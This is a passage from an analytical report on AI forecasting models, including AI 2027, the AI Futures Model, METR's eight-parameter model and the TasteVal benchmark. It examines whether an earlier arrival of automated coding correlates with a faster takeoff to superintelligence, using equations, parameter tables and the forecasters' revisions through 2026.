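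With Lifland's median inputs, an SC needed a time horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, and the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. Reaching that horizon from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings. These take six years if every doubling is equally long, but three if each takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave the second case a 45% probability. The simulation also allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

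The other method started from a forecast of when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for skills the benchmark doesn't test, such as handling large codebases. Lifland's median date for the SC was 2027 with the time-horizon method and 2028 with the benchmark method. Updates to the model in May 2025 moved these medians to 2029 and 2030.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) simulated what would happen after the SC arrived. They assumed it arrived in March 2027, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and placed two milestones between the SC and ASI. The first is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is vastly better at AI research than any human.

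For each step, AI 2027's takeoff simulation drew the number of years human researchers would need without AI. It converted this into calendar time using a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up software research. The multiplier rises during each step.

| Step | Median time for humans alone (years) | Progress multiplier, start to end | Median calendar time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
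| SC to SAR | 4, or zero in 15% of runs | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

For example, going from SC to SAR would take four years of human research, but only about five months if AI multiplies the pace of progress by 5 at the start and by 25 at the end. The median in the table is slightly lower because it includes the runs in which the SC is already an SAR.

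The median takeoff, from SC to ASI, lasted about a year, but the 80% interval ran from three months to more than 70 years. The tail is long partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland left out growth in training compute, so when software progress stalled in a run, nothing else drove AI progress.

Another reason is that a slow start made the rest of takeoff slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI would match a typical researcher at a leading company after about ten years' worth of research. If reaching SAR took five more, total research would have grown 1.5-fold. They defined the jump from SAR to SIAR as twice as large as the jump to SAR, so total research would have to grow by another 1.5², or 2.25-fold, which takes another 19 years' worth. If reaching SAR took ten years' worth instead of five, the jump to SIAR would take 60 years' worth.

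### Why the two simulations imply no correlation

No such link connected takeoff to the period before the SC. According to the instructions for the code, which Jurkovic and Lifland published as *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, each simulation has its own input file and script. No step passes draws from one simulation to the other, so they shared no sampled parameter.

Both simulations used a progress multiplier for the SC. The date simulation used it to estimate how much weaker AI would speed up research before the SC arrived. A higher multiplier would make the SC arrive earlier and shorten the takeoff after it, so drawing one value per run and using it in both simulations would have linked date and duration. But the takeoff simulation set the multiplier to 5 in every run, so it couldn't create a correlation between them.

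The modellers did correlate inputs within each simulation. In the benchmark method, they assumed that if one missing skill was hard for AI to acquire, the others probably would be too. In the takeoff simulation, they set a correlation of 0.8 between the time from SC to SAR and the time from a typical AI researcher to SAR. These correlations affect how widely the arrival dates and takeoff durations are spread, but not how the two are correlated with each other.

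Pairing dates and durations at random would give a joint distribution equal to the product of the two marginal distributions. Dates and durations would then be uncorrelated, and a quarter of the pairs would have both an SC earlier than the median and a takeoff shorter than the median.

Even that would stretch the results, because the takeoff distribution applies only to an SC in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought most barriers to an SAR in 2027 would also have prevented an SC that year. If so, an early SC is evidence that few barriers remain, and takeoff might be slower after an SC in 2035. The modellers therefore had reason to expect some dependence between date and duration, but their simulations could not represent it. They also consulted professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who gave a median of one year from SAR to SIAR, but that estimate also assumed an SAR in 2027.

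Sorting the randomly paired runs by ASI date would strongly link later dates to longer takeoffs, because the ASI date is the SC date plus the takeoff duration. With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon method gave an 80% interval of 2025 to 2039 for the SC date. That range is much narrower than the 70 years or more for takeoff duration, so nearly all of the latest ASI dates would come from runs with very long takeoffs.

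### One trajectory from coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model draws one set of inputs for each run and uses the same formulas throughout to simulate progress to the Automated Coder (AC), then to SAR, and then to ASI. An SAR in this model only has to match the best human researchers, without the 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers that *AI 2027* required.

In the AI Futures Model, takeoff depends partly on what happens before AC. If AI is already good at choosing experiments when it finishes automating coding, it reaches SAR sooner. The arrival date of AC also affects takeoff, because computing power grows more slowly in later years. In *AI 2027*'s takeoff simulation, by contrast, training compute stayed constant whatever the date.

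With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Project reported a median AC date of late 2030. Takeoff from AC to ASI lasted less than a year in 26% of runs and less than three years in 43%. The other 57% took longer, if they reached ASI at all. One commenter on the model put the median takeoff at five years. (These are the model's outputs. Lifland's personal forecast had a later AC and a somewhat faster takeoff.)

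The dates and durations come from the same runs, but each percentage describes only one of the two, so the percentages don't show whether the fast takeoffs mostly follow an early AC.

The project also compared the new model with *AI 2027*, this time measuring takeoff from the SC. The new model's median SC date was five years later than the time-horizon method's. Takeoff was also slower, with only 38% of runs as fast as *AI 2027*'s median of about one year. That share is higher than the 26% of runs that went from AC to ASI within a year, probably because the SC is harder to achieve and comes after part of the takeoff from AC is over.

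The new model made arrival later and takeoff slower, but mostly for different reasons. To explain the later arrival, the project compared a single run of each model with median inputs. The old model reached the SC in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the SC, partly because of a fix to a bug that had exaggerated the help from AI at intermediate levels of ability. Updated inputs, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the inclusion of compute for experiments each added about a year.

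The forecast takeoff became slower mainly because the project changed how it estimated whether software improvements would speed up further improvements. The new model also has fewer extremely fast or slow takeoffs, which the project attributed to growth in computing power. Because these changes reflect revisions to the modellers' views, they are not evidence of how arrival date and takeoff duration vary across the runs of either model.

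### Runs that reach the Superhuman Coder in 2027

The project's main evidence of a correlation is a comparison between all runs and those that reach the SC in 2027. The comparison uses b, the ratio of each doubling time of research speed to the previous one once AI has fully automated research. If one doubling takes ten months and the next takes seven, b is 0.7. The calculation includes only improvements in research taste, not extra computing power or better coding.

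When b is below 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. The project calls this a taste-only singularity, and it happens in 38% of runs. With median inputs, b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. The project chose 0.7 as the comparison's threshold because that was roughly the value in *AI 2027*'s takeoff model.

| | Share of all runs | Share of runs reaching SC in 2027 | Chance of reaching SC in 2027, relative to the average run |
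|---|---|---|---|
| b below 0.7 | 17% | 35% | 2.1 |
| b of 0.7 or more | 83% | 65% | 0.8 |

The project reported the two shares for b below 0.7, and the other figures follow from them. By Bayes' theorem,

P(SC in 2027 | b < 0.7) / P(SC in 2027) = P(b < 0.7 | SC in 2027) / P(b < 0.7)

The right-hand side is 0.35/0.17, or about 2.1, so runs with a b below 0.7 are about 2.1 times as likely as the average run to reach the SC in 2027, and about 2.6 times as likely as runs with a higher b. If 5% of all runs reached the SC in 2027, for example, about 10% of the runs with a b below 0.7 would, compared with about 4% of the others.

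The association is clear but leaves a lot of variation, since nearly two thirds of the runs that reach the SC in 2027 have a b of 0.7 or more. The precision of the 35% figure also depends on how many runs pass the filter. Its standard error would be almost 7 percentage points with 50 runs and about 2 with 500.

The comparison also shows only that the 2027 runs differ from the average. It doesn't show whether runs that reach the SC in 2035 differ from those that reach it in 2045, so the association could be concentrated in the earliest runs.

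More importantly, b strongly affects takeoff duration but is not itself a duration. How long takeoff lasts also depends on how long the first doubling takes and how many doublings are needed. If b stays constant, n doublings take

first doubling time × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

or simply n times the first doubling time when b is 1. The table below applies this to nine doublings, which is slightly more than the rise in *AI 2027*'s progress multiplier from 5 to 2,000. It is a simplified calculation, not output from the AI Futures Model.

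| b | Takeoff if the first doubling takes three months (years) | Takeoff if the first doubling takes a year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 20.8 |

A run with a b of 0.7 and a slow first doubling takes 3.2 years, while one with a b of 1 and a fast first doubling takes 2.3 years. In the full model, growing compute and better coding also speed up takeoff, so a run can be fast even if research taste alone would not make it fast.

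The published percentages confirm this. Only 17% of runs have a b below 0.7, but 26% go from AC to ASI in less than a year, so at least 9% of all runs are that fast with a b of 0.7 or higher. Similarly, at least 5% of runs take less than three years without a taste-only singularity.

The AI Futures Project states that faster takeoffs are correlated with shorter timelines in its model, but its supporting figures are for b. A more direct test would take the runs that reach the SC in 2027 and compare the share that reach ASI within a year with the share for all runs.

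Citing the project's separate results analysis, Lifland told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that the rate at which AI's research taste improves is by far the most important input for takeoff. That rate is one of the inputs used to calculate b, so b is a reasonable but incomplete guide to takeoff duration.

### How dates and takeoff forecasts changed in 2026

The project revised its forecasts several times in 2026, and its arrival and takeoff forecasts moved together in only some of those revisions. If new evidence had always moved them toward earlier arrival and faster takeoff, one might suspect that both rest on the same judgements.

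| Revision | Arrival date | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| January correction | SC slightly later | Slightly slower |
| First-quarter update | AC about 1.5 years earlier | Slightly faster for Kokotajlo |
| "Q2.5" update | AC slightly earlier | Somewhat slower from a change to the model, partly or wholly offset for Lifland by new inputs |

The January correction fixed an issue with the comparison between the new model and *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the dates much more, moving Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

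The main reason was that AI progress in coding was faster than either forecaster had expected. Both shortened their estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for AC from three years to one, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

These inputs mainly determine when AC arrives. The medians for a later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), also moved about 1.5 years earlier. A TED-AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The medians for AC and TED-AI moved by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed. That suggests takeoff duration changed little, although the gap between two medians need not equal the median duration. Kokotajlo's takeoff became slightly faster because of separate, minor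 changes to the takeoff inputs.

Kokotajlo expected an earlier AC and a faster takeoff than Lifland did. Replying to a reader, Lifland traced these differences to specific inputs. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, the model reached AC in June 2028. Using Lifland's doubling time instead delayed AC to October 2028, and also using Lifland's much longer time-horizon requirement delayed it to December 2029. With all of Lifland's median inputs, the model reached AC at almost the same time, in November 2029.

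The difference in takeoff came instead from how fast the two forecasters expected AI's research taste to improve. Kokotajlo expected faster improvement, and takeoff lengthened from 1 year to 1.75 years when that one estimate was replaced with Lifland's. Kokotajlo had both the earlier date and the faster takeoff, but this mostly reflected separate judgements about separate inputs.

The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made larger changes to the model but smaller ones to the dates. Besides time horizons, the project now had two more ways to estimate when AC would arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the project gave the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies.

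In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that AC would require an uplift of 20, and that the excess over 1 doubled every five months. The excess would therefore grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The full model adds feedback from automation and changes in the growth of compute and staff. All three methods gave similar dates for AC, and the overall forecasts moved slightly earlier.

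The simulation originally ignored the time needed to train a new AI system before developers could benefit from better algorithms. When the project added training runs, takeoff became somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. This makes sense because a training run of a few months matters much more to a takeoff lasting one year than to one lasting ten.

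By contrast, Lifland changed two estimates in ways that should shorten takeoff. Lifland raised the estimated rate at which AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, because early results from an evaluation suggested faster progress. Lifland also raised the estimated advantage of the best human researchers' taste over a typical researcher's from a factor of 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo, whose estimates were already similar or higher, did not change them.

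The change to training could also have altered the correlation between date and duration. If very fast takeoffs mostly follow an early AC, slowing them down would make takeoff durations in early and late runs more similar and weaken the positive correlation. The 17% and 35% figures are from the December 2025 version, before the project added training runs and the new methods for dating AC, and neither quarterly update recalculated them.

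The AI Futures Project also clarified that, from this update onwards, its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government action to slow it down. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, but the project's documentation had implied otherwise. Small differences between the 2025 and 2026 dates may therefore partly reflect a change in what was being forecast.

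Brendan Halstead joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a third forecaster for this update and used the joint distribution directly. With Halstead's inputs, 70% of runs reached AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were overconfident, lowered them to 60% and 80%, and reweighted the runs to match the lower figures when forecasting TED-AI.

This roughly doubled the weight of runs that reached AC after January 2035 and cut the weight of runs that reached it before 2030 by about a seventh. The reweighting did not change any run's takeoff duration, so if late runs tend to have slower takeoffs, the reweighted forecast puts more weight on slow takeoffs as well as later starts. In *AI 2027*'s separate simulations, putting more weight on late SC dates would not have changed the distribution of takeoff durations.

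## Research feedback parameters that change both date and speed

Each run of the AI Futures Model calculates both arrival date and takeoff duration from a single feedback loop, in which AI speeds up research and research produces better AI. A parameter that strengthens this loop throughout a run tends to make the Automated Coder (AC) arrive earlier and shorten the takeoff that follows, which makes the correlation between date and duration more positive. Other parameters affect mainly one of the two, and uncertainty about them weakens the correlation.

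### The loop in equations

The loop starts with coding. The model divides coding into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute rises. The model adds human and AI labour within each task, then combines the tasks with a CES function. The function's substitution parameter is −2, so extra labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. Coders working in parallel also slow each other down, so the model takes roughly the square root of the total. With a hundred times as much coding labour, the work goes only about ten times as fast.

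Research also needs computing power to run experiments. The model combines coding labour and experiment compute into experiment throughput, X:

X = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is coding labour after the square root is applied, and C is experiment compute raised to the power of 0.65 to allow for diminishing returns. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The modellers' median estimate of ρ is −0.155, so neither input can fully replace the other.

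Three more equations complete the loop:

research effort = X × T

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

effective compute = training compute × S

T is research taste and S is software efficiency. A company with twice the taste makes twice as much progress from the same experiments. Higher effective compute then lets AI automate more coding tasks and improves its taste, which raises research effort again.

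The parameter β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing the middle equation by S shows that the percentage growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to research effort divided by S^β. At the median β of 0.315, a tenfold increase in software efficiency roughly doubles the research effort needed to keep it growing at the same rate.

### When better taste is enough on its own

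To find the condition for a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate, suppose AI has fully automated research and hold experiment throughput and training compute fixed. Each doubling of effective compute produces m doublings of taste, so research effort grows in proportion to S^m. The growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to

S^m / S^β = S^(m − β)

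If m is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If m is less than β, growth slows down.

The same two parameters determine b, the ratio of each doubling time of research speed to the one before. Taste doubles each time S goes through 1/m doublings, which gives

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The AI Futures Project's median case in December 2025 had a β of 0.315 and an m of 0.248. At these values, taste doubles each time software becomes about 16 times as efficient, while the effort needed to keep growth steady rises by a factor of 16^0.315, or about 2.4. Because the required effort rises more than taste does, growth slows, and the next doubling of taste takes about 1.2 times as long.

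Estimates from 2026 fall on both sides of the threshold. In the model, m is proportional to the research-taste slope, which is how fast AI's research taste improves across the human range as effective compute grows. It is also proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the best researchers' taste to the median researcher's. The table combines the forecasters' median estimates of these two inputs from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* with the December 2025 value of β. Its results come from a simplified calculation, not from running the model.

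| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researchers' taste relative to the median | m | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

Under Kokotajlo's estimates, research taste doubles each time software becomes about 6.3 times as efficient. Keeping growth steady through that increase takes only 1.8 times the effort, so the next doubling of research speed takes about 11% less time.

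Takeoff duration changes gradually across the singularity threshold, so a run just below it and a run just above it have similar takeoffs. The difference is large when the values of b are further apart. Nine doublings take about 12 times as long as the first one if b is 1.07, and about 6.6 times as long if b is 0.92.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar condition, in which progress accelerates only if a parameter r exceeds 1. That parameter depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find and on how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The corresponding quantity in the AI Futures Model is m/β, which was about 0.79 in the December 2025 median case. *AI 2027*'s takeoff model had used values of 1.56 and 2.77 at different points. In both Forethought's model and the AI Futures Model, progress also slows as software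 approaches its physical limits, although the formula for b ignores those limits.

### Parameters that act before and after AC

Stronger diminishing returns, represented by a higher β, delay AC and lengthen the takeoff after it because the benefit of AI's help wears off sooner. If research effort doubles once and then stays constant, software efficiency grows twice as fast at first. Growth returns to its old rate once efficiency has improved ninefold with a β of 0.315, or fourfold with a β of 0.5.

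Experiment bottlenecks work in a similar way. Because ρ is negative, throughput has an upper limit no matter how much coding labour the company has. The modellers were very unsure of this limit, and their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research ran from 2 to 201 times. The table shows what three limits in that range imply for smaller increases in labour, with experiment compute held fixed and ρ at −0.155.

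| Speedup with unlimited coding labour | Throughput if L doubles | Throughput if L rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.28 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 1.46 | 3.3 |

AI that doubles coding labour (L) speeds up experiments by almost half if the bottleneck is weak, but by only 7% if it is severe. With a weak bottleneck, this speedup comes years before AI can replace the whole coding staff. With a severe one, even unlimited coding labour adds little speed during takeoff. Runs with weak bottlenecks should therefore tend to have both an earlier AC and a faster takeoff.

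Some evidence suggests that these parameters affect the date. *AI 2027*'s date model left out experiment compute, and it also ignored diminishing returns, an assumption the AI Futures Project says it hadn't realised it was making. Correcting each omission moved the predicted date of coding automation later. In its post, the project doesn't say how much such parameters contribute to the correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff, compared with the correlation it imposed between coding and taste.

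### Parameters that act mainly on the date

In the December 2025 version of the model, time horizons set the effective compute needed for AC. They keep growing after AC but no longer directly affect the results. The horizon's doubling time, the horizon required for AC and whether successive doublings get easier therefore mainly affect the arrival date.

Research feedback parameters can change the arrival date by many years. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing how much easier or harder each doubling gets could shift AC from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo tested a less extreme change, replacing accelerating horizon growth with a steady exponential trend while keeping his other inputs fixed. This delayed AC by five years, to 2034. A steady trend with a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to recent data, gave 2030.

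These parameters can still affect takeoff indirectly, because a later AC means that takeoff happens when computing power is growing more slowly.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the date less dependent on horizons by giving the most weight to coding uplift, partly because the uplift level corresponding to AC is much less uncertain and because it matters much less whether growth in uplift accelerates. In the model, current uplift and its growth rate together determine how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, which in turn determines how much effective compute AC requires. The uplift level for AC is still only approximate. The full model's median was a 32-fold speedup, but Kokotajlo used 20 in his simpler calculation because the full model leaves out the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people.

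### Parameters that act mainly on takeoff

The research-taste slope has little effect before AC because AI's taste matters only once it exceeds that of some of the company's researchers. AI then replaces those researchers in choosing experiments, and the company's taste is the average across everyone who chooses them, including AI. The December 2025 model assumed that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, with researchers at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times as good as the median. Under that assumption, AI that matches the median researcher raises the company's average taste by about 12%. AI one standard deviation above the median raises it by 46%, and AI that matches the top researchers multiplies it by 3.4.

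With Kokotajlo's inputs at the time, AI reached the median researcher's taste in May 2030, when it was making coding about ten times as fast. Most of the benefit of better taste would therefore come after that date.

The slope is the most important input for the time from AC to ASI, but a summary of the sensitivity analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, who later built the simpler model, lists six other inputs that could make this takeoff last more than six and a half years:

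- how far AI has to advance beyond the best human researchers before it matches top experts in every field
- the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024
- the ratio between the top and median researchers' taste
- how much research slows down with a tenth of the experiment compute
- the speed of research with unlimited coding labour
- AI's research taste when it reaches AC

The two inputs about experiment compute and unlimited coding labour also affect the period before AC, so they should help link arrival date and takeoff duration. The others mostly affect takeoff. Even the growth rate of software efficiency has limited effect on AC's arrival date, at least when time horizons set the requirement for AC. If software was improving faster in 2024 than the modellers thought, each past doubling of the time horizon must have taken more effective compute, so AC requires more too. This offsets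 much of the effect of faster growth on the arrival date.

### How uncertainty about the date weakens the correlation

Suppose the arrival date is A + N. A depends on parameters that also affect takeoff duration D, while N depends on parameters that have nothing to do with takeoff. If N is independent of both A and D, then

corr(A + N, D) = corr(A, D) × sd(A) / √(var(A) + var(N))

N adds to the spread of dates but not to their covariance with duration. The table shows an invented example in which A has a standard deviation of two years and a correlation of 0.6 with duration.

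| Standard deviation of N (years) | Correlation between date and duration |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.15 |

The feedback loop is equally strong in every row. An analyst who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that date and duration are barely related, because uncertainty about the date obscures the link. Uncertainty that affects only takeoff also obscures it.

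A forecaster who is confident about the coding trend should therefore expect a stronger correlation than the full set of runs shows. The 2026 change to coding uplift may also have strengthened the correlation, if the new method narrowed the range of dates without removing much of the variation in the shared parameters. The AI Futures Project hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

Date-only uncertainty also affects the project's comparison of runs that reach the Superhuman Coder in 2027 with all runs. Some of the 2027 runs are early because time horizons grew quickly rather than because AI gave research a large boost. These runs make the 2027 group more like the average, which should reduce the difference in the share with fast doublings. The imposed correlation between coding and taste counteracts this effect, because runs with rapid progress in coding also tend to have rapid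 progress in taste.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa built METR's model because the AI Futures Model was hard to understand and more sensitive to time horizons than Kwa thought reasonable. The replacement has no time horizons and no separate research taste. Its main equation is

dS/dt = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research that AI has automated. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so automating half the work doubles the labour on each of those. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

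Kwa made several conservative assumptions. For example, plentiful labour on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and time horizons add no separate acceleration. But labour and compute can substitute for each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model, so experiment compute never sets a hard limit on the speed of research, and progress is faster.

In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. The date is most sensitive to β and to how much effective compute it takes to raise the automated share. Kwa considered values of β from 0.3 to 1, and even a β of 0.9 gave a median of 2034. Slower automation alone would delay the median to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation took about 37 times as much effective compute. The relative importance of labour and compute made little difference, because both were growing quickly.

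METR's range for β also raises doubts about the taste-only singularity. The AI Futures Model's median of 0.315 is near the bottom of that range, and the AI Futures Project described its estimate as fairly aggressive. The two models define research input somewhat differently, so their values of β aren't strictly comparable. But if β were 0.5, all three forecasters' estimates of taste would give a b above 1.

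METR states that its model forecasts timelines and not takeoff, which it defines as the period after AI surpasses the best human researchers. Takeoff could be faster than the model suggests if superhuman taste made research far more efficient. The model therefore provides no evidence about how the date of AC correlates with the time from AC to ASI.

METR's model could still be used to measure the time from 50% to 99% research automation. Under METR's range of assumptions, that transition takes 3 to 8.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which would take 2.7 to 7.5 years at the early 2026 growth rate of about 1.1 OOMs a year. But every run begins in January 2026 with a quarter to a half of research already automated, so the date of 99% automation would depend almost entirely on the duration.

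### Measuring research taste directly

The AI Futures Project originally estimated the taste slope from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly tested part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results.

Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. To separate taste from coding ability, the AI being tested only describes experiments and reads reports on them, while a fixed coding agent implements them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and computing budget, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

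The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert baseline needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that an AI reaches in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before then.

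Models have made much less progress on final scores. The ratio of a model's best result within the full budget to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration, and Opus 5.5's result was only 1.14 times as good as the experts'. The compute multiplier is closer to T, which represents the speed of research in the AI Futures Model. But a model that reaches an expert's result in less than half the time can't necessarily go far beyond it.

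TasteVal could inform the research-taste slope. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of general capability. The AI Futures Project treats ECI as rising by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points of ECI, whereas Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026 implied that taste doubles about every 8 points.

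When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, the share of 10,000 runs with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability of ASI before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They didn't report the effect on AC or on takeoff duration. Since the slope acts mainly after AC, the earlier ASI date probably came mostly from a shorter takeoff.

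The result depends heavily on a trend less than a year old. The table applies the formula for b to several rates, starting from Kokotajlo's estimates in the earlier table and keeping β at 0.315.

| Source of the rate | ECI points per doubling of taste | b |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, before December 2025 | 15.7 | 1.57 |
| TasteVal since then, slow end of the 95% interval | 8.8 | 0.95 |
| Kokotajlo's inputs | 8 | 0.89 |
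| TasteVal since then, best estimate | 4.6 | 0.70 |
| TasteVal since then, fast end of the 95% interval | 3.1 | 0.63 |

With the best estimate, b is again close to its value in *AI 2027*'s takeoff model. But the confidence interval includes rates slightly slower than the one Kokotajlo was already using, and a taste-only singularity with this β would be impossible under the older trend.

TasteVal also leaves out much of what the AI Futures Model means by taste, including the ability to choose which problems to work on. The new forecast assumes that this ability improves as fast as the skills TasteVal does test. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing it, since models must judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. But Anthropic estimated that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time, and the labels record preferences rather than which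 project would have succeeded.

The tasks are also easier to measure than most research at leading companies because they run on one chip and have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. The drops were proportionally similar, so this test provides no evidence that taste improves more slowly on messier problems.

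Another limitation is that none of the 540 AI submissions Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The human submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not have called for one. But if further progress requires new ideas, the recent trend might not last.

The test could also understate AI's ability in other ways. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average and a human attempt cost $9,123, so a company could spend far more on each AI attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested only research done one experiment at a time, whereas AI companies run many experiments at once. They thought taste was probably improving faster for parallel research.

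TasteVal is not fully independent of the forecasts it might inform, because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead helped design it. Early results had already led Lifland to raise the estimated taste slope. Halstead also took them as evidence that AC would arrive earlier, reasoning that if human-level taste is closer than expected, human-level coding probably is too. That is a reason to correlate the two skills when drawing the inputs.

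Measuring the slope precisely would have two opposing effects on the correlation between date and duration. It would remove uncertainty that mainly affects takeoff, which should make the link through shared parameters easier to see. But it would also limit how much the correlation that the modellers imposed between coding and taste can contribute, because that correlation can influence takeoff only if taste varies between runs.

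## Whether a late arrival could bring a faster takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, wrote in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post that he wasn't sure the model's correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff was correct, and that he wanted to think about it more. Part of him expected the opposite, that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because of the "vast amounts of compute that will have piled up by then" and because the first methods to reach the key milestones would use compute inefficiently. If so, people would have less time to react once a late takeoff began, though they would have had more years to prepare.

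### What the argument requires

Kokotajlo offered this as an intuition and didn't work it out in detail. It holds only if chips accumulate for years while AI still falls short, which would mean that something other than a shortage of compute is limiting AI. The method that finally succeeds must also be wasteful, so that researchers (by then mostly AI) can quickly make it far more efficient.

In the same post, Kokotajlo named two limitations of current AI that he found especially plausible: it struggles to keep learning after training, and it needs far more data than people do. He thought AI might match people in both respects within a few years, and he wasn't sure that automating AI research required either. But if it does, and the solution takes until the 2040s, chips would already be plentiful when it arrived.

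The AI Futures Model's equations give a rough idea of the effect's size. Suppose two companies reach the Automated Coder (AC) with the same effective compute, but the second has ten times as many chips and software a tenth as efficient. With β, the model's measure of diminishing returns, at 0.315, the second company's software is about twice as easy to improve (10^0.315 ≈ 2.1). When coding labour is plentiful, ten times the compute for experiments also multiplies research effort by up to about 4.5 (10^0.65). The second company's software would therefore improve up to about nine times as fast at first. This simplified calculation assumes that research is equally productive at both companies.

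The effect largely disappears if progress has been smooth. A company that has steadily added chips has also been running experiments on them, so it has already found the easier improvements. The extra compute raises research effort, but past effort has made the software harder to improve, and in the long run these two effects roughly cancel. Accumulated compute gives a big boost mainly when a new method allows improvements that nobody has looked for yet.

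### Which parts the models include

Late arrivals in the AI Futures Model start with more compute because the model projects the leading company's supply forward in time. Takeoff still became longer when one of the modellers delayed AC to around 2040.

The model can also represent inefficient first systems, because any combination of chips and software that supplies enough effective compute can reach the milestone. But according to the AI Futures Project, software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI in most of its simulations, so few runs are likely to resemble Kokotajlo's case, in which developers reach the milestone with a great many chips and poor algorithms. GATE represents the room for improvement more directly by limiting how efficient software can become. A run that reaches full automation mainly by adding chips therefore has more software progress left to make.

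None of the three models includes the sudden discovery of a new method. In Davidson's framework, developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing approaches, not by finding new algorithmic paradigms. Outside the model, he estimated a probability of about 6% for a substantial jump around the human level, meaning one step equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

The FTM would also leave out part of the effect because its takeoff ends when AI can automate all cognitive tasks, whereas Kokotajlo's argument is about how fast AI improves after reaching a milestone. Davidson considered that later period separately and guessed that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, with software efficiency first doubling within a month. But he warned that software progress might have become much harder by then, which is more likely if AGI arrives after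 decades of research.

### A large stock of chips that grows slowly

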